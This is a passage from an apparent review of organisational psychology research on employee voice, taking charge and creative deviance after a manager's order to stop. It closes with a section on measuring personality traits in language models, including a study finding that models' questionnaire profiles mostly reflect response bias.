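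The scale for taking charge has ten statements, such as "This person tries to implement solutions to pressing organizational problems". A coworker or supervisor rates how well each one describes the employee. Employees therefore can't inflate their own scores, but a rater may still rate a person he likes highly on everything. Van Dyne and LePine (1998), in *Helping and voice extra-role behaviors*, followed 597 employees over six months and found that supervisors, peers and the employees themselves all distinguished helping from speaking up ("voice"), so the ratings reflect more than general approval.

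Raters do not agree closely about who takes charge, however. In one of the two samples in *Me or We?* (Moon, Kamdar and colleagues, 2008), a coworker and a supervisor rated each of 253 engineers on ten statements. Both sets of ratings were internally consistent, with reliabilities of 0.94 and 0.89, but they correlated at only 0.36. Some of the disagreement may be real, because coworkers and supervisors see different parts of an engineer's work. If most of it is error, a correlation between a trait and one rater's score should be divided by √0.36, or 0.6, to estimate how the trait relates to the behaviour that both raters recognise. An observed correlation of 0.20 would then become about 0.33.

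Researchers can count how often people speak up instead of relying on ratings. For *Dispositional antecedents of demonstration and usefulness of voice* (2011), instructors logged each time one of 244 students spoke up, and the researchers analysed whether students spoke up separately from how useful the instructors found their contributions. In a rating, the two can be confused, because a supervisor who finds someone's objections tiresome may not remember them as constructive and could give a frequent objector a low score for voice.

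Ratings and counts of this kind don't show what an employee does after the manager says no. Jonas's coworkers would probably agree that he often tries out new approaches. He might well score as high as Marta, since the two behaved alike until March.

### Agreeable people cooperate more and speak up less

LePine and Van Dyne (2001), in *Voice and cooperative behavior as contrasting forms of contextual performance*, studied 276 people in a laboratory. Contextual performance is what people contribute beyond the task itself. Cognitive ability was more strongly related to task performance than to voice (speaking up) or cooperation, while the reverse was true of conscientiousness, extraversion and agreeableness. More agreeable people cooperated more but spoke up less.

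A reversal of sign is stronger evidence that two things are separate than a low correlation between them, because poor measurement alone can produce a low correlation, even between two scales for the same trait.

Poor measurement can't explain why agreeableness correlates positively with cooperation and negatively with voice. If both behaviours expressed one quality, being a good colleague, and agreeableness correlated with that quality at 0.3, then loadings of 0.8 for cooperation and 0.5 for voice would give correlations of 0.3 × 0.8, or 0.24, with cooperation and 0.3 × 0.5, or 0.15, with voice. Measurement error would shrink both correlations towards zero but wouldn't make either negative. Only chance could do that, and in a sample of 276 a correlation below about −0.12 would rarely arise by chance if the true value were zero. A rater's liking for agreeable people doesn't explain the result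 either, because it would raise their scores for voice as well.

LePine and Van Dyne's results suggest that an employee can be both helpful and outspoken. If voice and cooperation were two ends of a single scale, so that speaking up more meant cooperating less, any trait related to both would be related to them in opposite directions. They report this contrast only for agreeableness, although conscientiousness and extraversion were also related to both behaviours.

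This evidence about deference is indirect, because an agreeable person may keep quiet to avoid friction with the group, and would perhaps do the same if no one in the room had authority. But the result shows that agreeableness, the trait closest to giving way, makes people less likely to argue, and arguing is the permitted half of what Marta does. A company that wants people like her won't find them by hiring the most accommodating candidates.

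One overall score for good conduct would tend to hide the opposite relations of agreeableness with cooperation and voice, because they would cancel out. The opposite relations of duty and achievement striving can cancel out in the same way within conscientiousness. Judge and colleagues suspected that this is why broad traits look less useful at work than some of their facets. They pooled 1,176 correlations from 410 samples, with 406,029 people, and related each of the thirty NEO facets to task performance, contextual performance and overall job performance. Their results supported the importance of the narrow facets in particular. They also discuss a principle from attitude research that a predictor works best when it is as general or as specific as the behaviour it predicts. Agreeableness as a whole suits a broad outcome such as getting on with colleagues, but predicting who will object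 to a manager's plan calls for a narrower measure.

### Duty, ambition and taking charge

In Henry Moon's escalation experiment, dutiful people were more willing to drop a failing project, while achievement strivers were less willing. Moon, Kamdar and two other colleagues then predicted that duty would also encourage people to take charge and achievement striving would discourage it. Moon reasoned that someone who protects the organisation by stopping a bad project would also want to fix a bad procedure.

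The first sample was 115 people with full-time jobs who were taking an evening MBA course. They filled in the personality scales and gave questionnaires to three coworkers. Two rated how fair the organisation was, and the third rated how far the student took charge. The second sample was the 253 engineers, who worked at an oil refinery in India. In each work group, the supervisor and one randomly chosen coworker rated the others. The coefficients in this table come from a regression that includes both facets, so each one estimates the effect of one facet among people who are equal on the other.

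| Who rated taking charge | Duty: correlation | Duty: coefficient | Achievement striving: correlation | Achievement striving: coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coworkers of the MBA students | 0.06 | 0.22 | −0.19 | −0.31 |
| Coworkers of the engineers | 0.03 | 0.14 | −0.23 | −0.31 |
| Supervisors of the engineers | 0.10 | 0.19 | −0.16 | −0.28 |

Moon and colleagues conclude that dutiful people are more likely to take charge, and their regression coefficients support this. The simple correlations do not, because they imply that of 100 people in the upper half on duty, only 51 to 53 would be in the upper half on taking charge, compared with 50 by chance.

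The difference arises because the two facets correlated at 0.50 in both samples. A dutiful employee is usually fairly ambitious as well, and ambition goes with taking charge less. With two predictors, the coefficient for duty is its own correlation with taking charge, minus the part that comes through achievement striving, divided by one minus the square of the correlation between the facets. For the MBA students this is

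(0.06 + 0.19 × 0.50) / (1 − 0.50²) = 0.155 / 0.75 ≈ 0.21

The published figure of 0.22 also adjusts for gender, time in the job and the fairness of the organisation. The second predictor hides the effect of the first until the analysis includes both, which statisticians call suppression.

The correlations in the table imply that the gap between a person's standardised scores (duty minus achievement striving) correlates with taking charge at 0.25 for the students and at 0.26 for both ratings of the engineers. People whose sense of duty exceeds their achievement striving tend to take charge more, and neither score is enough on its own. Moon and colleagues advise employers that a person with a strong sense of duty has the most potential to promote change. But an employer who hired on duty alone would also get many people high in achievement striving, and would see about as much taking charge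 as if she had ignored duty.

As in the escalation experiment, total conscientiousness predicted almost nothing. Its correlations with taking charge were −0.11, −0.09 and 0.01.

These results mean little unless duty and achievement striving are distinct traits, and the evidence that they are is stronger for the engineers than for the students. A one-trait model fitted the engineers' data badly, with an RMSEA (a measure of misfit, where lower is better) of 0.15, against 0.08 for a two-trait model. For the students the figures were 0.05 and 0.04, so one trait fitted nearly as well as two. After correction for measurement error, the two traits correlate at about 0.64 among the students and 0.56 among the engineers. The engineers' figure matches the estimate from Dudley and colleagues' meta-analysis for two narrow traits within conscientiousness.

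### Why ambitious people take charge less

The result for achievement striving is the firmer of the two because it appears in the simple correlations. Of 100 people in the upper half on achievement striving, 43 to 45 would be in the upper half on taking charge. This negative relationship is weak but surprising, because one would expect ambitious people to be the first to try to improve things.

Moon and colleagues explain this by who benefits from the change. Changing a procedure is politically risky, and the credit may go to the department. They cite work from the 1950s by David McClelland and others, in which people with a strong need for achievement avoided activities that offered them no personal reward. They also cite a 1992 study by Leaetta Hough, in which achievement striving was associated with promotion among managers but with worse performance among health care workers. Subrahmaniam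 Tangirala and colleagues argued in 2013 that ambitious employees may see speaking up as a threat to their own success, since it can challenge the supervisor's authority. On this view, ambitious people keep quiet to protect their own interests, though an observer could easily mistake their silence for deference.

Another possibility is that the ratings partly reflect how people feel about ambitious colleagues. Taking charge is defined as benefiting the organisation, so a coworker who thinks Jonas promotes new methods to get noticed may hesitate to agree that he solves the organisation's problems. The ten statements concern what a person does, which limits this effect, but a rater who distrusts someone's motives may also remember fewer of his contributions. The figure for supervisors' ratings was less negative than the figure for coworkers' (−0.16 against −0.23), as this explanation would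 predict if coworkers are the ones who compete with ambitious people, but the difference is too small to be good evidence for it.

The finding also seems to conflict with the questionnaires, where industrious people described themselves as more assertive. Judge and colleagues define the NEO's assertiveness facet partly as a tendency to "take charge and assume leadership". But leading people and improving how they work are different activities. An ambitious engineer may chair every meeting about his motor without trying to improve the booking system for the test benches. In Moon's escalation experiment, achievement strivers held on to projects that were their own responsibility, and here they did less about shared procedures. Both results fit people who work hard for aims they regard as their own.

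General ambition may be the wrong trait to look at. *A Meta-Analysis of Voice and Its Promotive and Prohibitive Forms* (2017) sorted the factors associated with voice into five categories and found that personal initiative was by far the most important of the dispositions. Initiative means starting things without being told to, which is different from persevering with them. A person could have plenty of initiative and still defer to every decision their superiors make.

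### To whom dutiful people owe their duty

Among equally ambitious people, the more dutiful ones do more to change how things are done. This is surprising because duty sounds like the part of conscientiousness closest to deference, but it makes sense if their duty isn't to the boss. Judge and colleagues describe dutifulness as being governed by conscience, ethical, and ready to fulfil moral obligations, without mentioning a superior. The obligation could be to the boss, the organisation or a principle.

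Duties to a manager, to a company and to a principle would lead to different behaviour. Suppose that Marta's manager insists on a test procedure that wastes €20,000 a year. If Marta feels her duty is to the manager, she follows the procedure and says nothing. If she feels it is to the company, she objects. A duty to a principle such as honesty gives her no particular reason to do either. Now suppose that the company could sell more motors by leaving a failed safety test out of its brochure, and that the manager wants it left out. Marta would go along with this if her duty were to the manager or the company, and would refuse only if it were to the principle.

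The taking-charge studies are evidence against the idea that duty means pleasing one's superior. If it did, dutiful people should leave established procedures alone, especially where the culture expects respect for rank. Moon and colleagues describe India as such a culture, yet among the refinery engineers duty had a positive coefficient in both coworkers' and supervisors' ratings of taking charge. Supervisors may have rewarded dependable people with good ratings, but that would not explain why coworkers rated them highly too. The escalation experiment supports the same conclusion, since dutiful participants gave up a failing project to save the organisation's money.

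The studies cannot distinguish commitment to the organisation from commitment to a principle. Taking charge is defined as acting for the organisation's benefit, so refusing to do something profitable but wrong doesn't earn anyone a high score. In the first sample, Moon and colleagues also removed an item about cheating from the duty scale because it made the scale less reliable. The remaining items concerned being responsible and dependable, which an employee can show by serving the company well. A scale built mainly on such items would probably miss someone whose sense of duty brings her into conflict with her employer.

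Prohibitive voice, which means warning that a practice is harmful, would separate these two possibilities. Promotive voice means suggesting improvements. In a 2016 study of 291 employees and their managers, Kakkar, Tangirala and colleagues found that people with an approach orientation, who are drawn towards possible gains, made more suggestions and gave fewer warnings. People with an avoidance orientation, who focus more on preventing losses, did the reverse. Neither orientation is duty, but the result shows that one trait can be positively related to one kind of voice and negatively related to the other. A study that tested duty against the total of suggestions and warnings could therefore miss the warnings that a duty to principle would produce.

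Kakkar and colleagues also found that the effects of both orientations depended on how far employees believed a particular kind of voice was expected of them in their daily work. This suggests a fourth candidate for what duty is owed to, the role itself. A safety inspector who thinks her job includes raising alarms does her duty by raising one, though in a different job she might do it by following instructions without comment. Jeong and colleagues' experiments fit this reading, since dutiful participants took more care over quality when cues suggested that quality was the norm. If duty is mostly owed to a role, it has no fixed relation to obedience, and a dutiful employee's response to an order to stop will depend on whether she thinks accepting it is part of the job. Marta may believe that her role includes both arguing against a cancellation and complying with it once she has lost.

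### Fair procedures

An employee's surroundings also affect whether she speaks up. LePine and Van Dyne's 1998 study of 441 employees in 95 work groups examined personal factors, such as self-esteem and satisfaction with the group, along with the group's size and whether it managed itself. Moon and colleagues looked at fairness, distinguishing procedural justice from distributive justice. Procedural justice means that the organisation makes decisions consistently and without bias, lets people give their views and has a way to correct mistakes. Distributive justice means that rewards match what people contribute.

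Employees took charge more where procedures were fairer. The coefficients were 0.32 for the students, and 0.25 and 0.22 for the engineers as rated by coworkers and supervisors, about the same size as the effects of duty and achievement striving. Fair rewards mattered less, with coefficients of −0.03, 0.10 and 0.16 in the same order, and only the last was statistically significant. Moon and colleagues suggest this is because employees in a culture with strong respect for rank direct their efforts at the supervisor who controls the rewards. But the coefficient for coworkers' ratings of the same engineers was only 0.06 lower, so the two may not really differ.

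Among the engineers, who rated both themselves and their company, those who scored higher on duty thought the company's procedures were fairer (a correlation of 0.26), while achievement striving was unrelated to perceived fairness (0.03). Among the students, whose coworkers rated the organisation, duty was also unrelated to fairness (−0.02). Dutiful people apparently do not work in fairer organisations than others do, but they may see their own as fairer. People who trust how a decision was reached have more reason to accept it when it goes against them.

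Moon and colleagues collected all their data at about the same time, so the direction of cause is uncertain. An engineer whose proposals have succeeded may come to think well of the procedures used to approve them. That can't explain the result among the students, because other people rated the fairness of the students' organisations, and the link with taking charge was just as strong.

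## Employees who carry on after being told to stop

An engineer can trust the way her company reaches decisions and still think that one of them is wrong. Studies of speaking up and taking charge end at the point where the manager refuses. *Stealing Fire* (Mainemelis, 2010) describes one thing employees do next, which it calls creative deviance and defines as violating a manager's order to stop working on a new idea. This can happen once or many times, secretly or openly, and the definition assumes that the employee uses some of the company's time or materials. Jonas fits it exactly. "Creative" refers to the work of developing an idea, so he would still be a creative deviant if the motor never ran.

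Management researchers use several related terms, and the differences affect what their surveys measure. Bootlegging means working on an idea without permission when nobody has forbidden it. Prosocial rule breaking means breaking a company's rules to help the company, a colleague or a customer, for example by skipping a form so that a customer gets a spare part the same day. Constructive deviance covers all rule breaking with honourable intentions, including whistle-blowing, while destructive deviance covers acts such as theft and sabotage. "Constructive" refers here to the motive, whereas constructive persistence, as Marta shows it, stays within the rules. An engineer who ignores an order to stop because he wants to help the company therefore shows both constructive deviance and defiant persistence. Mainemelis classes creative deviance as neither constructive nor destructive, because when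 an employee defies the order, nobody knows whether the idea will help the company or waste its money.

### Why companies that ask for ideas get defiance

Mainemelis took his main idea from the sociologist Robert Merton, who argued that people break norms more often when their society urges them towards a goal but does not give all of them legitimate means to reach it. In Mainemelis's version, the goal is creativity and the norm is obeying managers. A company that holds idea competitions, praises its inventors and makes it safe to suggest things will collect more proposals. Developing them takes money, equipment and working hours, which rarely grow as fast as the number of proposals. Mainemelis calls this shortage structural strain, and it means that managers have to stop many of the people the company has encouraged.

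Suppose Marta's company can develop ten ideas a year and its employees propose 12, so managers issue two orders to stop. After a campaign for new ideas, employees propose 60, and managers issue 50 orders. If one in ten people defies such an order, the company goes from one case of defiance every five years to five a year, although nobody's personality has changed.

Mainemelis expects two other conditions to raise the share who defy. One is autonomy, such as a rule that employees may spend 15% of their time on their own projects. It gives people a chance to carry on unnoticed, and usually easier access to equipment. The other is late evaluation, which gives them time to grow attached to an idea. Jonas had worked on his motor for a year. A manager who stopped him in the second week would probably have met less resistance, though she would also have known less about the motor. Creativity researchers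 recommend both conditions, so a company that follows their advice also makes defiance more likely.

Quick, severe and certain punishment would deter defiance, but might also make employees afraid to propose anything. Mainemelis therefore expects companies that value creativity above obedience to punish some cases, ignore or forgive others, and reward some of those that succeed. This keeps the rule in place and leaves the employee with most of the risk of failure.

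Inconsistent punishment can make it worthwhile to carry on with a lower chance of success. Suppose success would be worth €50,000 to Jonas in bonuses and promotion, and a punishment for failure would cost him €10,000. If the company punishes every failure, carrying on pays him on average when his chance of success is above about 17%. If it punishes only half of the failures, the threshold falls to about 9%. An engineer with a 12% chance would therefore do better on average to stop under the first policy and carry on under the second.

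Two studies give the theory some support. In *When Breaking the Rules Relates to Creativity* (2018), Petrou, van der Linden and Salcescu asked 83 employees in the Netherlands how readily they broke rules to work more efficiently, and asked a coworker or supervisor to rate each employee's creativity. Employees who broke rules more readily tended to be rated somewhat more creative, with a standardised coefficient of 0.25. In a second study, employees kept a daily diary. The link between rule breaking and creativity was strongest on days when the job demanded creative solutions and the organisation also put obstacles in the way.

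The diary result fits the claim that rule breaking helps people be creative under strain. It does not show that strain makes people break rules, because Petrou and colleagues treated rule breaking as a lasting tendency of each employee. Employees also rated their own creativity, and people who break rules have a reason to believe the result was worth it.

The other study, *In direct breach of managerial edicts* (Sarpong, Appiah and colleagues, 2018), looked at defiance itself. It drew on interviews at a software firm and a media firm in south-west England with ten employees whom several colleagues had nominated as exceptionally creative, and with four managers. Creative deviance was widespread in both firms. Three practices encouraged it: a heavy emphasis on costs and returns, the suppression of dissenting views, and inconsistent responses to earlier violations. Mainemelis had described inconsistent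 enforcement as a way to keep creative deviance within bounds, whereas Sarpong and colleagues describe it as a cause. Their study can't settle the question, because both firms enforced their rules inconsistently and there was no stricter firm to compare them with.

Sarpong and colleagues also set out four ways an employee might respond to an order to stop. The employee can drop the idea and propose others later, drop it and propose fewer ideas, leave the company to develop it elsewhere, or refuse to stop. Marta's response isn't on the list, because she drops the motor but may still argue for it later.

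### Risk-taking and commitment to the company

Strain explains why some companies have more defiance than others, but not why one engineer defies an order to stop and another in the same laboratory obeys it. Tenzer and Yang (2018), in *Personality, values, or attitudes?*, looked for the difference among employees of a German engineering and electronics company. They wrote to all 1,350 members of its internal innovation platform, and 909 replied. They then selected those who said they often felt constrained by the organisation in pursuing their ideas, since only such people have a choice between conforming and defying. Of these, 457 gave complete answers.

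They measured a personality trait, risk propensity (willingness to take risks); a value, allocentrism (putting the group's harmony and goals before one's own); and an attitude, commitment to the company. An employee one standard deviation above average in risk propensity was about 11 percentage points more likely to report creative deviance. An employee equally far above average in commitment was 7 points less likely to report it, and one equally far above average in allocentrism was 5 points less likely.

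When Tenzer and Yang put all three into one model, only risk propensity still had a clear effect, of about 10 points. The reason is that they overlap. Risk propensity and commitment correlated at −0.43, so committed employees were on average more cautious. The effect of commitment among people who are equally willing to take risks is roughly

(−7 + 0.43 × 11) / (1 − 0.43²) ≈ −3 points

and the matching calculation for risk propensity gives 10, the published figure. More than half of what looked like the restraining effect of loyalty was therefore caution. This matters for how we understand deference, because an employee who stops from fear of the consequences may carry on if he thinks nobody will find out.

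The German survey's main weakness is its measure of creative deviance, which probably captures persistence against resistance more than defiance. Employees answered yes or no to a single question: "Did you have to pursue innovative activities even against organizational resistance?" The question doesn't mention an order. Marta, who argued for her motor against a sceptical manager, could truthfully say yes, and so could Jonas. In the sample, 73% said yes. That would be a very high rate of disobedience, given that Barry Staw and Richard Boettger found in a laboratory study, cited by Mainemelis, that people tended to follow even obviously flawed orders.

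The measure of allocentrism has a similar problem. It consists of two statements, "I care about what others think of me" and another about feeling uncomfortable when you don't know what colleagues think. Both describe a wish for approval, which an employee can also get from teammates who admire him for ignoring the boss.

### Conscientiousness, openness and the missing measure of grit

In *Unlocking Creative Potential*, Martin and Ismail (2025) surveyed 214 employees in and around Kuala Lumpur who said that a manager had rejected one of their ideas. Conscientious employees reported less creative deviance (continuing to work on a rejected idea), with a standardised coefficient of −0.18, and employees high in openness reported much more (0.70). Confidence in one's own creativity made no difference.

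The result for openness is too strong to take at face value. After correction for measurement error, openness and creative deviance correlated at 0.85, about as strongly as grit and conscientiousness do. Personality almost never predicts a specific behaviour that well. The correlation is probably so high because the two questionnaires overlap. Openness includes seeing oneself as someone who "comes up with new ideas", and one creative deviance item is about continuing to improve new ideas that the supervisor did not approve. People who think of themselves as inventive will tend to agree with both. The employees also rated themselves on everything in one sitting, which pushes correlations up.

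The coefficient for conscientiousness is more believable but hard to interpret. One of the six conscientiousness statements is "I am careful to avoid making mistakes", which expresses caution more than hard work. The negative coefficient may come from caution, as the effect of commitment in the German company mostly did. An idea without a supervisor's approval is also different from one that a supervisor has told someone to drop.

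None of these studies gave employees a grit scale. Grit would very likely correlate with creative deviance even if it had nothing to do with deference, because only people who still want to continue would defy an order to stop. If 80% of gritty engineers and 40% of the others still want to continue, and half of those people in each group defy the order, the gritty group has twice the rate of creative deviance. A survey could correct for this by asking people whether they still wanted to pursue the idea when the manager told them to stop, and comparing only those who did.

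### Duty, ambition and breaking rules for the company's good

Duty and achievement striving also relate differently to prosocial rule breaking, as they did to behavior in the studies of failing projects and of taking charge. At four Chinese companies, 216 employees rated themselves on the dutifulness and achievement striving scales of the NEO inventory. Three months later, their supervisors rated how often they broke rules to work more efficiently or to help others. Dutiful employees broke rules slightly more often (a correlation of 0.16) and achievement strivers slightly less (−0.24). Among 100 people in the upper half on duty, about 55 would be in the upper half on rule breaking, compared with 42 among 100 in the upper half on achievement striving. Education predicted rule breaking better than either trait did, with a correlation of 0.43.

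As in those earlier studies, the two effects would almost cancel out in a total score, leaving a correlation with rule breaking of only about −0.05. Petrou and colleagues cite earlier research by Jason Dahling and colleagues, which found that conscientious people break fewer rules for the company's sake. The discrepancy makes sense if a broad conscientiousness score also includes order and caution, which the Chinese survey did not measure.

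The effects of both facets depended on how much freedom employees had in their work. Where autonomy was high, the coefficient was 0.33 for duty and −0.32 for achievement striving. Where it was low, both were close to zero. Tightly supervised employees have few chances to break a rule for good or bad reasons, so their personalities can't make much difference. This agrees with Mainemelis's view that autonomy gives people the opportunity for creative deviance, but the opportunity affects people differently.

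Supervisors rated the rule breaking, so employees weren't rating themselves on everything. But supervisors can rate only what they notice, and ambitious employees may hide their rule breaking better because they have the most to lose from a reputation for it. If Jonas is ambitious, his manager could give him a low score for rule breaking even though he was in the workshop every evening.

Even if the result for duty is sound, it doesn't follow that dutiful people defy orders to stop. Skipping a form helps a customer immediately, and the rule's author isn't present, whereas an order to stop work on a motor comes from a particular person who has thought about the case. In the escalation experiment, dutiful people were more willing to abandon a failing project. They might well break a pointless rule but accept a cancellation, if they thought that both served the company.

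Destructive deviance is linked to different traits. According to *The Influence of Personality Traits on Volunteers' Workplace Deviance*, Berry and colleagues' 2007 meta-analysis found that low agreeableness and low conscientiousness were the strongest predictors of workplace deviance, and that low agreeableness predicted deviance aimed at other people. A general score for rule breaking at work would therefore combine employees who insult colleagues and steal with employees who skip forms to help customers, and the traits linked to it would depend on which group was larger.

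### Ownership, loyalty and the wish to help

Traits are only part of the explanation, since the same person may let one idea go and fight for another. Shukla, Bennett and colleagues (2024), in *Disobeying the Leader*, proposed that the difference lies in psychological ownership, the feeling that an idea is one's own. Across three studies using several methods, people who felt more ownership engaged in more creative deviance. Creative deviance was associated with social undermining, in which other people acted to damage the employee's standing or relationships. Employees who had a good relationship with their manager were undermined less.

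The link with ownership suggests that a manager could make an order to stop easier to obey, for example by bringing in a second engineer before the decision, so that nobody thinks of the motor as Jonas's alone. Nobody in these studies tried that.

Other people defy an order for someone else's sake. Shukla and Kark (2020), in *Now You Do It, Now You Don't*, argue that the wish to help others can lead to creative deviance. Their example is Daniel Gold, an Israeli brigadier general who continued work on the Iron Dome missile-defence system in 2005 despite opposition from the defence establishment. He said he did it to save lives. Israel's state comptroller criticised the unauthorised work, and in 2012 Gold won the Israel Defense Prize for it.

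Shukla and Kark argue that an employee owes something to several people at once, including customers, colleagues and the supervisor. If he cares most about the customers, he will put their needs above the supervisor's order. They add that people tend to take in information that suits their motives. An engineer determined to save lives will notice every sign that the system could work and may barely register his manager's reasons for stopping. Disobeying with good intentions can still do harm, and the article lists lost money and a damaged relationship with the supervisor among the likely results. It reports no data, so the link between a wish to help and creative deviance is so far a reasonable guess.

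Loyalty to the organisation can also lead employees to carry on after being told to stop. The social psychologist Dominic Packer proposed a normative conflict model of dissent, in which the members who identify most with a group are the most willing to challenge its norms when they think those norms harm it. According to the model, members who identify less have little reason to challenge the norms, and can conform without conviction or drift away. *Loyal rebels?* tests the model on constructive deviance at work, where it would mean that some employees break norms because they are loyal.

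This seems to contradict the German survey, in which committed employees reported less creative deviance. Both can be right if commitment has opposite effects depending on what employees think of the decision. Suppose commitment correlates with defiance at 0.3 among the third of employees who think their company is harming itself, and at −0.2 among the rest. The average, weighted by group size, is about −0.03. In a survey that didn't measure what employees thought of the decision, commitment and defiance would look almost unrelated.

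Packer's definition of dissent also includes just saying that the group is wrong, as Marta does. A loyal employee could be quick to argue and still accept the result readily. To find out whether loyalty leads anyone to carry on in the workshop in the evenings, as Jonas does, a study would have to record what committed people do after losing the argument.

### How managers give the order and respond to defiance

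The manager's response can affect whether the employee defies them again. *Leaders' responses to creative deviance* (2016), which Mainemelis co-wrote, reports a study of 226 pairs of leaders and employees at two advertising firms in China. The study classified leaders' responses as forgiving, rewarding, punishing, ignoring or manipulating. Forgiving and punishing influenced how much creative deviance the employee engaged in later, while rewarding, punishing and manipulating influenced how creative the employee's later work was. Punishing was the only response that influenced both, so a manager who punishes defiance also affects the employee's creative work.

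Leaders' responses depended on the combination of how much the employee had defied them and how far they generally supported creativity. This makes cause and effect hard to separate, because a supportive leader may forgive more and also attract employees who take more liberties. Still, the study followed the sequence from defiance to response to later behaviour, which the single surveys in Germany and Malaysia could not do.

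How an authority gives an order may matter as much as what it does afterwards. Stijn Van Petegem and colleagues (2015) found that adolescents were more inclined to defy parents they experienced as controlling, for example by using pressure or threats. The explanation is reactance, an urge to restore one's freedom when someone threatens it, which can make people do the opposite of what they are told.

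Reactance can cause defiance without any perseverance. A teenager who stays out later because his father shouted at him may have no interest in the party. Withdrawing the order would test which is at work. If Jonas's manager told him he was free to continue and he then lost interest, reactance had been keeping him in the workshop, but if he kept working as before, he cared about the motor. Teenagers depend on their parents in ways that engineers don't depend on managers, so the family research shows only that reactance is worth looking for at work.

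### The successes that companies remember

Much of the appeal of creative deviance comes from stories, and Mainemelis opens with five. A designer built the prototype of Pontiac's Fiero sports car after managers had ordered him three times to stop. The engineer Charles House developed large display screens at Hewlett-Packard against an order from co-founder David Packard. An engineer at 3M invented a machine for slitting tape after his manager had told him to move on or lose his job. A scientist at the Japanese company Nichia ignored written orders for months, caused several explosions in his laboratory and invented bright LED lighting. The director of *The Godfather* overrode Paramount's instructions on plot, cast, budget and location. The last case doesn't quite fit the definition, because Paramount was telling him how to make the film, not ordering him to stop.

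All five stories ended well, which is why people still tell them. Mainemelis expects creative deviance to lead to a useful product less often than approved work does, but he expects the products that do result to be radical more often. Suppose 200 employees defy an order and four succeed. The company celebrates the four, and the other 196 have good reason to keep quiet. Someone who collects inventors' stories will conclude that defiance works, when it failed 98% of the time. To learn how often defiance succeeds, a researcher would need a list of orders to stop, recorded when managers gave them, and would have to track what happened after each one, including those that employees obeyed.

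Success stories also make the original orders look worse than they were. Market research at House's company predicted that the whole world would buy no more than 50 of his displays, and the company eventually shipped 17,769. A manager who believed the forecast still had good reason to cancel. Mainemelis argues that when a manager orders an employee to drop a new idea, nobody can know whether the order is correct. Nobody can know the outcome at that point, but a manager can know the odds, and an order that is right on the odds will sometimes stop a product that would have succeeded.

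Companies also change the stories afterwards. Hewlett-Packard later gave House a "Medal of Defiance", but praised him in its text for defying market studies and left out the orders he disobeyed. 3M wrote in its official history that its engineer "persevered in classic 3M style". Mainemelis reads this as a way to honour the result without endorsing the disobedience. It also means that companies record successful defiance as perseverance, when they would probably have called the same conduct insubordination if it had turned out worse. People may do the same when they rate a colleague's perseverance or describe their own. Their ratings would then overstate the benefits of perseverance and hide how often it involved ignoring a manager.

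### Predictors of constructive and defiant persistence

The table collects the predictors from this section and the last one. It uses speaking up and taking charge as proxies for constructive persistence, although neither measure records whether the employee accepts the decision afterwards. Most studies of defiant persistence relied on self-reports of rule breaking or resistance, and hardly any recorded an explicit order to stop. The evidence ratings account for both problems. A dash marks a relation that none of these studies tested.

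| Predictor | Kind | Constructive persistence | Defiant persistence | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal initiative | Personality | More speaking up | – | Strong: a meta-analysis |
| Agreeableness | Personality | Less speaking up | Less destructive deviance | Strong for destructive deviance, moderate for speaking up |
| Duty | Personality | More taking charge among equally ambitious people | More prosocial rule breaking | Moderate, but with no order to stop |
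| Achievement striving | Personality | Less taking charge | Less prosocial rule breaking that supervisors notice | Moderate, but with no order to stop |
| Risk propensity | Personality | – | More | Weak to moderate: 457 employees, one vague question |
| Conscientiousness as a whole | Personality | No clear relation to taking charge | Less | Weak: self-reports, and a scale that includes caution |
| Openness | Personality | – | More | Weak: overlapping questionnaires |
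| Grit | Personality | – | – | None |
| Ownership of the idea | Motive | – | More | Moderate: three studies by one team |
| Wish to help others | Motive | – | More, in theory | None yet |
| Loyalty to the organisation | Motive | More dissent when a norm seems harmful | Less, but mostly because loyal employees are cautious | Mixed |
| Fair procedures | Situation | More taking charge | – | Moderate: two samples |
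| More ideas than the company can fund | Situation | – | More | Weak: theory, with indirect support from diaries |
| Inconsistent enforcement | Situation | – | More | Weak: interviews at two firms |
| Forgiveness or punishment after earlier defiance | Situation | – | Changes later defiance | Moderate: 226 pairs at two firms |
| Controlling authority | Situation | – | More, among adolescents | Weak for employees |

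## Measurements of these traits in language models

Every correlation so far describes a group of people. DeYoung and colleagues found a correlation of 0.18 between industriousness and politeness among 481 adults, meaning that the harder workers tended to be slightly more polite. A language model, a program that has learned from a large amount of text to predict what comes next, is only one case, so researchers need something that varies before they can correlate its traits.

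Some studies compare different models, treating each as if it were one person filling in a questionnaire. Others compare personas of a single model, which are characters with their own traits that the model can enact. The same model could answer as Marta in one conversation and as Jonas in the next. A few studies compare one model before and after a change, such as further training.

These comparisons can give different answers. Suppose ten companies each release a model. Five spend heavily on making theirs persistent and obedient, and the other five spend little on either. Across the ten models the two traits will correlate strongly, because both depend on the budget. Any of the ten could still play a character who is persistent and disobedient, and a company that trained its model only for more persistence might find its obedience unchanged. A developer who wants a persistent agent that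 stops on request mostly needs to know how training for persistence would affect obedience, and a comparison of companies can't show that.

### Comparing different models

Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, gave 56 models 24 measures of risk-taking and a 300-question Big Five questionnaire that 20,993 people had also answered. Anyone can download 46 of the models, and the other ten are proprietary, from companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. They wanted to know whether the models differ in personality or only in how they use the answer scale, since some models pick high numbers whatever the question and others pick low ones.

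Their test includes statements that describe opposite ends of the same trait. Suppose one statement is "I get my work done", another is "I waste my time", and answers run from 1 (disagree) to 5 (agree). A conscientious respondent with no bias might answer 4 to the first and 2 to the second. A respondent of average conscientiousness who prefers high numbers might answer 4 to both. A questionnaire with only statements like the first would give these two respondents the same score.

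A respondent's average answer is θ + *b* on the forward statements and 2*m* − θ + *b* on the reversed ones, where θ is the trait, *b* the bias and *m* the middle of the scale. Because the trait has opposite signs in the two averages and the bias has the same sign, their covariance across respondents is the variance of the bias minus the variance of the trait. The correlation ρ between the two averages is therefore negative if respondents differ mainly in the trait and positive if they differ mainly in bias. The share of the variation that comes from bias is (1 + ρ)/2.

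| Trait | People: ρ | People: share from bias | Models: ρ | Models: share from bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness | −0.74 | 13% | 0.64 | 82% |
| Agreeableness | −0.69 | 16% | 0.61 | 81% |
| All five traits | −0.69 to −0.82 | 9–16% | 0.61 to 0.81 | 81–90% |

Five of the 56 models gave the same answer to all 300 questions. Leaving them out lowers the models' correlations to between 0.55 and 0.74, which is still far from the human figures.

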